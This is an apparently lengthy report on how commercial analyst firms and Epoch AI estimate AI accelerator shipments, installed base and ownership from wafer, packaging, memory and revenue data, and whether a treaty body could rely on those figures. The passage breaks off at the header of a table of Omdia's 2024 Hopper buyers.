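# Proprietary industry estimates of AI chip shipments and installed base, and whether a treaty body could rely on them

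## What the analyst firms count, and who can see it

Commercial research firms estimate how many AI chips the world makes, who buys them and how many are in use. The best known are SemiAnalysis, TrendForce, Omdia, IDC and DIGITIMES. They sell their full figures to investors and companies in the chip industry. Everyone else sees only parts of them, such as a growth rate in a press release or a total in a newspaper. Chipmakers seldom disclose how many units they sell, so these partial figures make up much of what governments, journalists and researchers know about the world's stock of AI computing power.

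The chips are AI accelerators, processors built to train or run AI models in a data center. Nvidia sells the most, to many different buyers. Its accelerators are called GPUs (graphics processing units) after their original use. Google and Amazon also design accelerators, the TPU and Trainium, mainly for their own data centers. The industry calls these custom chips or ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits). In China the leading design is Huawei's Ascend.

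### From the factory to the data center

Nvidia, Google and Amazon have their chips made by a foundry, usually TSMC of Taiwan. The foundry prints the same circuit many times on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into dies. Advanced packaging then joins one or more dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK hynix, Samsung or Micron. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Some dies and packages fail, and the share that works is called the yield. A manufacturer such as Quanta builds the finished packages into servers and racks. A data center operator then takes delivery, connects power, cooling and network, and switches the racks on.

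So several different chip counts can be correct on the same day. Cambricon, a Chinese designer, produced 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436, according to annual report figures cited by the research group Epoch AI. A chip's owner may also not be its main user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* notes that Amazon owns its Trainium chips, but the AI company Anthropic is by far their largest user. Chips can also reach a data center and sit unused. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026), a server forecast of 30 November, describes a huge backlog of work at North American AI data centers that lack electricity.

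Shipments are the chips delivered in a period. The installed base is the chips in place and usable at a given date, which means past deliveries minus those retired, lost or not yet set up. Most figures that reach the public are for shipments.

Chips also differ greatly in computing power, so adding them up requires a common unit. The usual choice is the H100, the Nvidia chip in widest use in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a free public dataset, divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a ratio of about 2.3, so one million of them equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 has a ratio of 0.26, so one million of them equal 260,000. Two fleets with the same number of chips can therefore differ almost ninefold in computing power. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because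 the ratios are based on specifications rather than measured performance.

### The firms and their products

SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model* has the most detailed public description of any of these products. The model covers 22 vendors, more than 85 chip types and more than 60 buyers, quarter by quarter from 2021, with forecasts to 2030. For each chip type, it gives units shipped, average price and the memory attached. For each major buyer, it gives shipments and installed base, converted into computing power. SemiAnalysis counts each chip type twice, from factory capacity and from shipments, and reconciles the two counts. Subscribers receive an Excel workbook, dashboard access, update notes and webinars.

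The accelerator model is one of fourteen that SemiAnalysis sells to institutions. Another tracks more than 5,000 data centers. A subscription to the firm's newsletter, which has over 284,000 readers a month, does not include any of the models. SemiAnalysis advertises the models to hyperscalers (the largest cloud operators, such as Microsoft and Amazon), chip suppliers and investors, for uses such as working out how many accelerators a rival will deploy. An earlier sales page also named governments among the clients for the firm's research service, so a state can already be a customer, though the product is designed around investors' questions.

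TrendForce, a Taiwanese firm with roots in tracking memory prices, mostly counts servers. Its main relevant product is a quarterly report, one edition of which is *AI Server Industry Analysis-1Q25* (2025). The free summary puts 2024 shipments of all servers at 14.6 million but cuts off before giving the market's value. A reseller sells the quarterly report and a datasheet together as TrendForce's *DRAMeXchange Market Intelligence Service*. Readers can also buy shorter, cheaper updates such as TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2025).

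DIGITIMES, also Taiwanese, is both a news publisher and a research house. DIGITIMES (2026) advertises connections with more than 1,200 members from top technology companies in Taiwan, where much of the hardware is built. The free abstract of DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecasts 25.951 million units for 2027, including 9.096 million from Nvidia and 8.009 million from Google, and predicts that custom chips will outsell GPUs for the first time. The breakdown of Nvidia's shipments by model is in the paid part. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) also includes a free forecast of 2.123 million units from Chinese vendors, but the rest of the report is paid.

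Omdia, part of the listed company Informa TechTarget, sells a forecast of AI processors for data centers. Its August 2025 press release gave the totals in dollars: $123 billion shipped in 2024, $207 billion expected in 2025 and $286 billion by 2030. Omdia says the paid version splits the market by region, industry, memory content, computing performance and power consumption.

IDC, a global market research firm, tracks shipments of many kinds of electronics and publishes headline results free for products such as smartphones. Its figures for accelerators in China became public by another route, described below. TechInsights, better known for taking chips apart, sells reports on the server market. Investment banks and brokers, including Morgan Stanley, Bernstein, HSBC, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, write chip forecasts for clients who trade chip stocks. Outsiders mainly see these forecasts quoted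 elsewhere.

Where sellers list a price, the range is wide:

| Product | What the buyer gets | Listed price |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis accelerator model | Excel workbook and dashboard | On request |
| TrendForce AI server quarterly report | Membership | $45,000 |
| TrendForce AI server package, through a reseller | Annual subscription for five users | $40,000 |
| TrendForce server bulletin | Membership | $7,700 |
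| DIGITIMES China accelerator report | Single report | $1,000 or $1,500 |
| Omdia server and chip research | Subscription | None shown |
| Epoch AI chip sales dataset | Data files | Free |

### How a paid figure becomes a public one

More of the data becomes public than the price list suggests, because there are several levels of access short of the full workbook. The press release is the lowest level. In August 2026 TrendForce forecast that AI server shipments would grow 31% in the year and that nine large cloud companies would together invest more than $886.7 billion, as Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) reported. A reader cannot work out from such growth rates and spending totals how many chips any company holds.

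Newspaper quotations reveal more, since a journalist may obtain a whole table from a paid report. Newsletters contain long arguments and charts, but the charts sometimes lack the crucial axis. For example, according to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis has published the relative growth of Trainium production over time but not the number of chips. Only customers who buy the full model see volumes by chip and by chip buyer.

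In December 2024, the Financial Times published Omdia's estimate that Microsoft had bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100's generation) that year, about twice as many as any rival. Other outlets repeated the estimate, and some presented it as more certain without any new evidence. Fortune (2024) credited Omdia and called the figure an estimate. Data Center Dynamics also credited Omdia, but only after stating Microsoft's lead as fact in its opening sentence. PC Gamer named Omdia too, but introduced the figures as "the actual numbers".

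IDC's count for China became public in much the same way. On 1 April 2026 Reuters reported on an IDC document it had reviewed. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) carried the story, which said that about 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, some 2.2 million of them Nvidia's. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* then repeated the figures third-hand, including about 812,000 units for Huawei. A reader checking Huawei's number can trace it to Reuters, and from there to a document that only IDC's customers can open.

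Sometimes the figures change on the way. SemiAnalysis revised its accelerator model on 13 November 2026, only 11 days after the previous release, and by 16 November 456X Semi-AI (2026), in *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*, had put many of the new totals into a newsletter. A day later EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) ran them as general news. Forecast spending for 2028 had dropped 28% to $758 billion, and for 2030 it had dropped 40%. (Even after the cut, the model has buyers spending $392 billion in 2026, well above what Omdia had forecast in 2025 for the end of the decade.)

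A Chinese financial wire story of 26 November, *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩 已看到价格降温迹象* (马, 2026), gave the same spending totals but changed two other results. According to 456X Semi-AI, SemiAnalysis had lowered its forecast for the total area of accelerator silicon over 2026–2030 by 17%, and still expected the area to grow by 80% in 2028. The wire story said chip shipments would fall by 17% between 2026 and 2030, which turned a smaller increase into a decrease. It also reported a 66% cut to the forecast of Nvidia's computing revenue in 2030 as a 66% drop in demand for Nvidia's chips. A reader without the workbook has no direct way to catch either error.

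### Public datasets and their private inputs

The main free alternative to the paywalled data is Epoch AI's chip sales dataset, which anyone may download and reuse. Epoch AI last updated the files on 24 November 2026. Unlike the commercial firms, it also publishes its reasoning and much of its code.

Epoch AI's dataset incorporates some of the paid estimates. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts from the company's reported revenue and takes chip prices partly from analysts and the press. For Huawei, it directly combines volume estimates from SemiAnalysis, Bernstein and others. For Cambricon, it uses estimates from Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, IDC and SemiAnalysis as corroboration, but gives no error ranges for them because outside analysts do not publish their models. Its figures on who owns the chips also mix company disclosures with analyst estimates and capital spending, according to Epoch AI (2026).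 Epoch AI discloses all this, but readers cannot see how the analysts produced their estimates, and the Huawei figures depend on those estimates almost from the start.

Analyst firms draw on one another's data, which makes it hard to tell how many independent counts exist. *Weekly*, a newsletter digest from Chip Briefing, reprints a New York Times passage of 29 July 2026 that cites Epoch AI for an estimate of about 20 million AI chips in the world's data centers. The Times said that the industry's lack of transparency made measurement difficult and that it had relied on groups including Epoch AI, Cleanview and SemiAnalysis. Since Epoch AI draws on SemiAnalysis, agreement between those two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

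The unit is also uncertain. Epoch AI puts total sales through 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, while the newspaper sentence gives its figure in chips. The sentence alone isn't enough to tell whether these are different quantities that happen to share a number, or whether the original unit was left out before publication.

The difference would matter a great deal under an international agreement that limited computing power, because such an agreement needs a current count of chips by owner. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, a count seven months old misses half the total. SemiAnalysis already sells roughly this kind of count, with quarterly figures for more than 60 buyers, and its competitors sell parts of one. Could a treaty body, the organisation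 that checks compliance with the agreement, rely on these figures without being able to inspect how they are produced?

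## Two ways to count chips: from the supply chain and from revenue

The paid models are closed, but the arithmetic behind such estimates is public. Analysts count AI accelerators in two main ways. A supply-side estimate starts from factories' capacity to produce processor dies, packaging and memory. A revenue-based estimate divides chip revenue by the price of one chip. Epoch AI publishes worked versions of both, and most of the numbers below come from them. The paid models may use other inputs, adjustments or extra steps.

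### From wafers to finished chips

A supply-side estimate tracks chips through production, starting with the number of logic wafers, the ones that carry processor dies, that a foundry makes for a given design. Each wafer is a disc 300 mm across, so the size of the die determines how many fit. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation accelerator, uses two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI. About 62 of these dies fit on one wafer, excluding an unusable 3 mm rim and the partial dies around the edge.

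Some of the 62 will not work. Defects land all over the wafer, and a large die is more likely to catch one than a small die. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026), a paper on chip design, handles this with a standard formula, the negative binomial yield model:

yield = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α)

Here A is the area of the die, D is the average number of defects per unit area, and α describes how strongly the defects cluster. Multiplying the yield by the number of dies on the wafer gives the number of good dies. Exact yields for Blackwell are not public, so Epoch AI skips the defect formula and assumes a yield between 40% and 70%, with 60% as the most likely value.

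TSMC then packages the chips by setting the processor dies and HBM stacks on an interposer, a base layer of fine wiring that connects them. It makes the interposers on wafers too, which analysts call "CoWoS wafers." An estimate that confuses these with the logic wafers will be badly wrong. The bigger the package, the fewer fit on a wafer. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, counts 29 packages per wafer for Nvidia's Hopper chips and 12 for AMD's larger MI300 series in *Artificial intelligence: Supply chain constraints and energy implications* (2025). When a package fails its test, TSMC cannot recover the dies and memory inside it.

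Finally, each package needs memory. A B200 carries eight HBM stacks with 192 gigabytes in total. The older H100 has room for six stacks but usually uses five, with a blank piece of silicon in the sixth position for support.

A chip needs all three inputs, so the scarcest one limits output:

**chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (logic, packaging, memory)**

- logic = logic wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip
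- packaging = packaging wafers × packages per wafer
- memory = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip

Packaging yield is outside the bracket because a failed package wastes all three. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* dataset uses the same relations in reverse to calculate how many wafers and how much memory a given number of chips must have used.

### What ten points of yield are worth

Suppose, using invented quantities, that Nvidia secures 10,000 logic wafers, 10,000 packaging wafers and 1.2 million HBM stacks for the B200. This example uses Epoch AI's central die yield of 60%, a packaging yield of 90%, which is within Epoch AI's range of 65% to 95%, and a Morgan Stanley estimate, cited by de Vries-Gao, of 14 packages per wafer.

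The logic wafers hold 620,000 dies, of which 372,000 work, enough for 186,000 chips. The packaging wafers have room for 140,000 chips, and there is enough memory for 150,000. Packaging is the scarcest, so Nvidia can start only 140,000 packages. At a 90% yield, it produces 126,000 finished chips.

The die figures can be checked against a published cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the logic silicon in one chip at about $900. Epoch AI prices the wafer at $17,000, which works out to $914 per pair at the 18.6 good die pairs per wafer used here.

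The table changes one thing at a time, and then repeats the test with fewer logic wafers.

| Case | Logic allows | Packaging allows | Memory allows | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 186,000 | 140,000 | 150,000 | 126,000 |
| Die yield falls from 60% to 50% | 155,000 | 140,000 | 150,000 | 126,000 |
| Packaging yield falls from 90% to 80% | 186,000 | 140,000 | 150,000 | 112,000 |
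| Only 6,000 logic wafers, die yield 60% | 111,600 | 140,000 | 150,000 | about 100,400 |
| Only 6,000 logic wafers, die yield 50% | 93,000 | 140,000 | 150,000 | 83,700 |

Losing ten percentage points of die yield cuts output by a sixth when logic is the scarcest input, but has no effect when packaging is, because Nvidia then has spare dies. Losing ten points of packaging yield cuts output by 11% in the starting case and would cut it by the same share in any other. So even a perfectly accurate die yield would not be enough to calculate the number of chips unless the analyst also knew which input was scarcest.

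Die yield is uncertain by more than ten points. With 6,000 logic wafers, Epoch AI's full range of yields gives 67,000 to 117,000 chips. The number of packages per wafer is uncertain too. De Vries-Gao thought 14 was high for a new and troublesome packaging process and used seven instead, which would cut the packaging limit in this example to 70,000.

### The scarcest input keeps changing

In July 2023, packaging was the scarcest input. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), a SemiAnalysis article, reported that TSMC was using less than 70% of the production lines that could make H100 dies. Nvidia ordered wafers well before it needed them, and TSMC stored them nearly finished, in what the industry calls a die bank, until packaging capacity became available. An analyst who counted only logic wafers that year would have overestimated the number of finished chips.

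In 2025 packaging and memory were both in short supply. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic output. In Epoch AI's quarterly figures, the four companies' share of packaging capacity fell from 99% in the first quarter to 84% in the last, while their share of HBM rose to 97%.

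By March 2026, logic had become the tightest constraint. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, also for SemiAnalysis, described a shortage of TSMC's 3 nm wafers, since all the main accelerator families were moving to that process at once. The packaging shortage was easing. They calculated that if TSMC gave AI companies a quarter of the 437,000 3 nm wafers meant for smartphones in 2026, those wafers would yield about 0.7 million more of Nvidia's Rubin chips or 1.5 million more Google TPU v7s, provided that there was also enough memory and packaging.

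That result implies six or seven Rubins per logic wafer, compared with 18 or 19 B200s in the example above. Rubin is a new chip on a process new to Nvidia's accelerators, so the analysts may have assumed a lower yield. They may also have included the 3 nm wafers that a Rubin system needs for its CPUs and network switches. The ratio alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so an outsider who wanted to reuse the figure for another chip would have to guess.

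### Where the wafer counts come from

The formula requires wafer counts, which TSMC does not publish. TSMC does publish its revenue from each generation of manufacturing process, so Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated price per wafer. TSMC's 3 nm revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was $8.01 billion, which at $20,000 a wafer implies shipments of about 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI considers any price from $17,000 to $22,000 plausible, which would mean between 364,000 and 471,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis's figure for the same quarter was 385,000. Across 2025, Epoch AI's counts were between 4% and 13% above SemiAnalysis's, which is close given how wide the price range is.

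This means that a supply-side estimate can contain a revenue-based estimate. If the assumed wafer price is wrong, every later step carries the error.

Packaging capacity is harder to estimate, because TSMC discloses neither wafer counts nor a figure that converts easily into them. Analysts and trade publications report a monthly rate at the end of each year, such as 35,000 to 40,000 wafers at the end of 2024. An annual total therefore depends on an assumption about how quickly TSMC reached that rate. Greenpeace's *Appendix A. Methodology*, also written by de Vries-Gao, multiplies the top of that year-end range by twelve and gets 480,000 wafers for 2024. His *Joule* article uses an analyst total of 327,400 for the same year.

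The two calculations differ even more on chips per wafer. The Greenpeace appendix gives nine H100s per packaging wafer, while the article gives 29. The chip's dimensions support the larger number. The H100's processor die measures 814 square millimetres, and Epoch AI allows 121 for each of the six memory positions. That adds up to an interposer of 1,540 square millimetres, and at most 29 of that size fit on a wafer. Nine per wafer would require an interposer more than twice as big.

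Yet the Greenpeace appendix and the article reach similar totals for 2024, about 3.1 million and 3.3 million Hopper chips respectively. The appendix assigns three times as many wafers to Hopper but gets a third as many chips from each, so the differences nearly cancel. Anyone comparing only the totals would wrongly conclude that the two calculations confirmed each other.

The split between customers adds another estimate. De Vries-Gao's sources gave Nvidia about 158,000 packaging wafers in 2024, Epoch AI calculated 187,000 and JPMorgan estimated 192,000. Forecasts for 2026 are further apart:

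| Source of estimate | Nvidia's packaging wafers, 2026 | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | about 595,000 | Wafers Nvidia will need |
| Creative Strategies | about 650,000 | Wafers Nvidia has secured |
| DIGITIMES | 800,000 to 850,000 | Wafers Nvidia has booked |

The Morgan Stanley figure appeared in SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) and the DIGITIMES figure in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. Creative Strategies, a research firm, published its own in *Masters of the Supply Chain*. The figures variously measure need, allocation and bookings, and a buyer may book more than it will use. Still, the gap between the lowest and highest figures is 255,000 wafers, or about 3.6 million accelerators at 14 packages a wafer.

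Memory makers do not consistently report how much HBM they sell. Epoch AI therefore estimates the whole market from one supplier: it takes that company's HBM revenue and divides by its market share, which it gets from the analyst firm Counterpoint Research. The result is in dollars, $11.2 billion for the last quarter of 2025. Turning dollars into chips requires a price per gigabyte and a decision about which chips the memory went into. At $15 a gigabyte, $11.2 billion would buy enough memory for 3.9 million B200s. Nvidia's later B300 carries 288 gigabytes instead of 192, so the same money would equip only 2.6 million of those. (For Huawei, stocks of imported dies and memory make the sum harder still.)

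A chip shipped in April contains silicon made in the winter, so the count also depends on the delay assumed between logic wafer and finished chip. Different Epoch AI pages put this delay at 10, 12 and 16 weeks. The choice makes little difference over a full year, but when shipments are growing fast it can change which quarter many chips are counted in.

### How SemiAnalysis counts from both ends

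Since each step is uncertain, a second count that doesn't depend on factory capacity is a useful check. SemiAnalysis's accelerator model includes one.

For its supply view, SemiAnalysis uses foundries' wafer starts, packaging bookings and memory makers' production plans to estimate how many chips the industry could make. The demand view is the number of chips shipped each quarter, which the firm says it tracks independently of the capacity estimate. Analysts then reconcile the two.

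SemiAnalysis's inputs are more detailed than those in the open estimates. For packaging alone, it lists wafer counts, package sizes, dies per wafer and yields at TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Amkor and ASE's subsidiary SPIL. It also counts the steps in which machines attach dies to packages. It tracks rack assembly for each customer at manufacturers such as Quanta, a stage close to delivery. Patel and colleagues say some of its information comes from channel checks, the industry's term for asking suppliers and customers about orders and production.

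Suppose the supply view gives one million chips of some type and the demand view gives 900,000. SemiAnalysis tells customers that shortages show up first in such gaps. For example, there may be enough packaging for a million chips but too little memory. The missing 100,000 may also be finished and waiting in a warehouse. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers once the US allowed the exports. Or the chips may still be in production, or may never have existed because the analyst assumed too high a yield. Finally, they may have gone to a buyer the analyst missed. A treaty body would care most about this last case, but it couldn't distinguish it from a wrong yield using the two totals alone.

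The value of counting twice depends on how the analysts resolve disagreements between the two counts. SemiAnalysis's public description includes no rule for this. An analyst might trust shipments over capacity, adjust the yield until the two match, or average the two. Any of these would make the counts agree in the final workbook, so a customer who wants to judge the method would learn more from the counts before they were reconciled.

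### From revenue to chips

The revenue-based method avoids the factory almost entirely:

**chips = revenue × the chip's share of that revenue ÷ average selling price**

Counting from revenue works best for Nvidia, which reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter and often comments on which products sold. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Blackwell brought in $11 billion. Epoch AI puts the average price of a Blackwell chip in its usual configuration at between $33,000 and $42,000. Nvidia therefore sold between 262,000 and 333,000 of them.

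Choosing a price per chip is difficult because Nvidia sells some accelerators as separate components and others inside complete servers. In May 2023 SemiAnalysis estimated that the eight H100s in a server cost about $24,000 each, while the whole server cost about $34,000 per H100. Nvidia's revenue includes both kinds of sale, so dividing all of it by the server price gives too few chips, and dividing by the component price gives too many. Epoch AI accounts for this by widening its price range. For Blackwell, the evidence suggested $35,000 to $40,000, and Epoch AI calls its final range "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of that.

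For other companies, the share of revenue that comes from AI chips is also uncertain, which adds to any uncertainty about price. AMD reports a single revenue figure for its data center business, which includes ordinary server processors. Epoch AI estimates that AI accelerators made up 25% to 40% of that revenue in the second quarter of 2025, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion.

Google's TPUs are even harder to count, because Google doesn't disclose how many it makes and until recently didn't sell them to anyone. Its supplier, Broadcom, turns Google's designs into a manufacturable chip, orders production from TSMC and sells the finished TPUs to Google. Broadcom is a listed company and reports its AI revenue, which Epoch AI uses to count TPUs in four steps.

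Broadcom's AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year was almost exactly $20 billion. Some of this came from networking equipment. Broadcom's managers said custom accelerators made up 65% of AI chip revenue in the third quarter, and Epoch AI assumes the share held for the whole year. This gives about $13 billion in revenue from custom accelerators.

The next step is to estimate Google's part of the $13 billion, which Broadcom does not report. For 2024, Meta, Broadcom's other main customer for custom accelerators at the time, had to disclose that it spent about $987 million with Broadcom, because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting this left $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. For 2025, Epoch AI tried several methods. Google's capital spending rose by roughly 75%, and if its spending on TPUs grew at the same rate, it paid Broadcom $12 billion to $13 billion. Other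 analysts put Google at about 90% of Broadcom's custom accelerator revenue, or about $12 billion. Estimates from further analysts ranged from $11 billion to $13 billion.

The last two steps are to split the money among TPU versions and divide each share by that version's price. The chip count depends heavily on the split. Epoch AI's median prices are $4,100 for the v6e, which is meant mainly for running models, and $12,000 for the v7. Google's $12 billion would have bought 2.9 million chips if spent entirely on the v6e, or one million if spent entirely on the v7. The actual number is in between, and Epoch AI estimates the split from launch dates, press reports and conversations with people who know the TPU program.

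### What does a TPU cost?

Google and Broadcom do not publish the price, so Epoch AI estimates it from the cost of the parts. For a v7, the processor dies, memory, packaging and other components cost between $4,600 and $5,500 in total. If Broadcom's gross margin is 60%, the cost is 40% of the price, so a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $12,500.

Broadcom's managers have given only hints about that margin. In early 2024 the chief executive said the custom chip business could earn margins similar to the company's overall figure, then around 75%. Statements in 2025 suggested a lower margin. The bank UBS estimated 55%, and in 2026 the chief executive firmly rejected a suggestion of 45% to 50%. Epoch AI settled on a range of 50% to 65%. If a chip costs $5,000 to make, raising the assumed margin from 55% to 65% raises its estimated price from about $11,100 to $14,300. That cuts the estimated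 number of chips by 22%, a larger effect than ten points of die yield had in the B200 example.

Other estimates of the v7's price disagree by even more. Applied to the same $1.2 billion of revenue, they give:

| Price of one TPU v7 | Source | Chips for $1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | A semiconductor research firm | 150,000 |
| $12,000 | The Information, a news outlet, and Epoch AI's median | 100,000 |
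| $13,000 | Another analyst | about 92,000 |

The highest count is 63% above the lowest, even though the revenue is not in dispute. The firm behind the $8,000 figure wasn't an obvious outlier, since its prices for three earlier TPU versions were close to Epoch AI's: $3,000 against $2,700, $6,000 against $6,000, and $4,000 against $4,100. Similar prices for the older chips did not predict similar prices for the new one. This matters because the newest chips account for most of the computing power that a treaty would be meant to limit.

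A revenue-based estimate can also be roughly right about the number of chips but wrong about their computing power. In January 2026, after feedback from experts, Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates by slightly lowering Broadcom's margins and assuming that Google had switched to newer versions sooner. The estimated number of TPUs rose by about 5%, but their total computing power rose by 36% because the newer versions were much faster, according to the changelog of Epoch AI (2026). If an agreement set its limits in H100-equivalents, the computing power estimate would be the one that mattered, and it depended mostly on informal advice about production schedules.

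Epoch AI estimates its uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each uncertain input from its assumed range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. For the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI's central estimate was 441,000 TPUs, with a 90% interval from 261,000 to 628,000, so the top is 2.4 times the bottom. The interval reflects only the assumed ranges and doesn't account for values outside them. For example, Epoch AI gives a range of $9,800 to $14,700 for the cost of a v7, so the interval would not account for a true cost of $8,000.

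The calculation is getting harder as the business grows. For early 2026, it relied partly on Broadcom's own forecast of $10.7 billion in AI chip revenue for the next quarter. Broadcom now has six confirmed customers for custom accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), so subtracting one disclosed customer no longer isolates Google. Epoch AI has so far used the price Google pays its suppliers. Once outside buyers such as Anthropic purchase TPUs, there is also the price they pay Google, and dividing revenue from one type of sale by the price from the other would give the wrong count.

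### Which inputs anyone can check

The inputs to both methods range from audited accounts to educated guesses. This is where Epoch AI gets the main ones:

| Input | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's computing revenue, Broadcom's AI revenue, TSMC's revenue by process | Financial reports | Public |
| Memory in each Nvidia chip | Product specifications | Public |
| Custom accelerators' share of Broadcom's AI revenue | Rounded remarks to investors | Public, but imprecise |
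| Packaging capacity | Analysts and trade press | Bought, or obtained from contacts |
| Prices of wafers, memory and Nvidia chips | Analysts and press reports | Mostly bought, or obtained from contacts |
| TPU versions made in each quarter | Experts, analysts and launch dates | Contacts and judgment |
| Google's share of Broadcom's custom accelerator revenue | Capital spending and analyst estimates | Judgment |
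| Die and packaging yields | Ranges based on similar products | Judgment |
| Delay between wafer and shipment | Typical industry times | Judgment |

The public inputs are mostly dollar totals, and nearly all the information used to convert them into chip counts comes from contacts or judgment. Epoch AI says the uncertainty in its component estimates comes from how it allocates revenue, converts chips into components and treats inventory. It is more confident in its annual totals than in its figures for single quarters.

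A paid model could improve on this. If SemiAnalysis learns actual packaging bookings from suppliers, it can replace Epoch AI's assumptions with something close to fact. But some cells in its workbook may hold the same kind of guess, stated more precisely, and outsiders can't tell which ones. De Vries-Gao used analysts' figures only as a last resort, warning that they may be biased and that closed models are hard to validate, and recommended comparing several sources.

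The two methods share inputs, which makes comparing their results a weaker check. Epoch AI's price for a TPU depends on estimates of die yield and wafer prices, which the supply-chain method also uses. Its cost estimate for a B200 divides Nvidia's packaging bill by a projected 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips, so the estimate itself depends on a chip count. An error in the yield or the forecast could skew both counts in related ways.

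When independent estimates disagree, an unpublished method makes it hard to find out why. Epoch AI converted its TPU count for 2025 into 81,000 packaging wafers. Global Semi Research estimated about 80,000. JPMorgan estimated 96,000 but listed them under Broadcom, so its figure may include accelerators for Meta. That could explain all of the difference, or JPMorgan may have thought that Google was getting more chips. Epoch AI could not determine which, because JPMorgan's method is not public.

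## From chips shipped to chips owned and running

Even a perfect production count would not show who has the chips. Nvidia sells much of its hardware to server makers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro rather than to the final owners. Its filings give the revenue shares of its largest customers without naming them, and most of these customers are such intermediaries.

Nvidia itself has to estimate who ends up with its chips. It calculates sales to indirect customers from sources including purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data, according to its annual report, as quoted by Epoch AI. On that basis, Nvidia attributed 76% of its data center revenue from Taiwanese customers to final buyers in the US and Europe. If a treaty body asked Nvidia for a list of owners, the list would therefore be partly an estimate.

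### How analysts assign chips to buyers

Analysts work from server makers' sales, company filings, capital spending and contacts in the industry.

Taiwan's listed companies publish their sales every month, which gives early evidence on servers. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's AI server build chain widens as rack suppliers outpace peers*, found much faster growth at suppliers of AI racks, liquid cooling and high-value connectors than at other companies in the same supply chain. But a monthly sales total doesn't show whose racks a company built, so an analyst needs a source at the server maker or its customer who is willing to talk.

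Filings can show how much of a chipmaker's revenue comes from large groups of buyers. For the quarter ending in January 2025, Nvidia said "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half of its data center revenue. A year later it said "hyperscalers" accounted for slightly over half. Epoch AI takes the first group to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and the second to be those four plus Meta. If so, the original four's share had fallen, even though the two statements sound nearly the same.

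Dividing that half among the companies takes more guesswork. In January 2025, Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta at 9.3%, Amazon at 7.5% and Google's parent Alphabet at 5.6%. Five months earlier they had ranked Alphabet above Amazon.

A company's capital spending provides a rough check on estimates of how much it buys from Nvidia, mainly for Microsoft and Meta, which rely on Nvidia for most of their AI computing. Epoch AI first assumed that Meta had kept its 2024 share of about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue. That implied that a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending went to Nvidia in 2025, during an AI building boom. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. The check works less well for Amazon, which also builds warehouses, and for Google, which spends heavily on its own TPUs.

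The last step converts revenue shares into chips. Large buyers pay less per chip, so their share of the chips is higher than their share of the revenue. If they get a discount of *d* and make up a share *h* of the market, they get (1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many chips per dollar as the market average. With half the market and a discount of 5% to 10%, they get 3% to 6% more chips per dollar.

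A few owners disclose enough that analysts don't have to infer their holdings from shipments. CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in AI chip rental, reported 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later, an increase of 1,472 watts per added chip. For 2025 it reported only its power capacity, which grew by 490 megawatts. Epoch AI allowed for the higher power use of newer chips and calculated that CoreWeave had added about 247,000 GPUs. Most of the largest owners publish no comparable count.

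### Omdia's list of Hopper buyers

Omdia's December 2024 list is the best-known attempt to identify who bought Nvidia's Hopper chips, and it is the source of the often-repeated figure for Microsoft's purchases. heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* reported that Omdia also counted AMD's competing MI300 accelerators and the custom chips that buyers designed for themselves.

| Buyer | Nvidia Hopper chips, 2024 | AMD MI300 chips | Own custom chips |
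|---|---|---|---|
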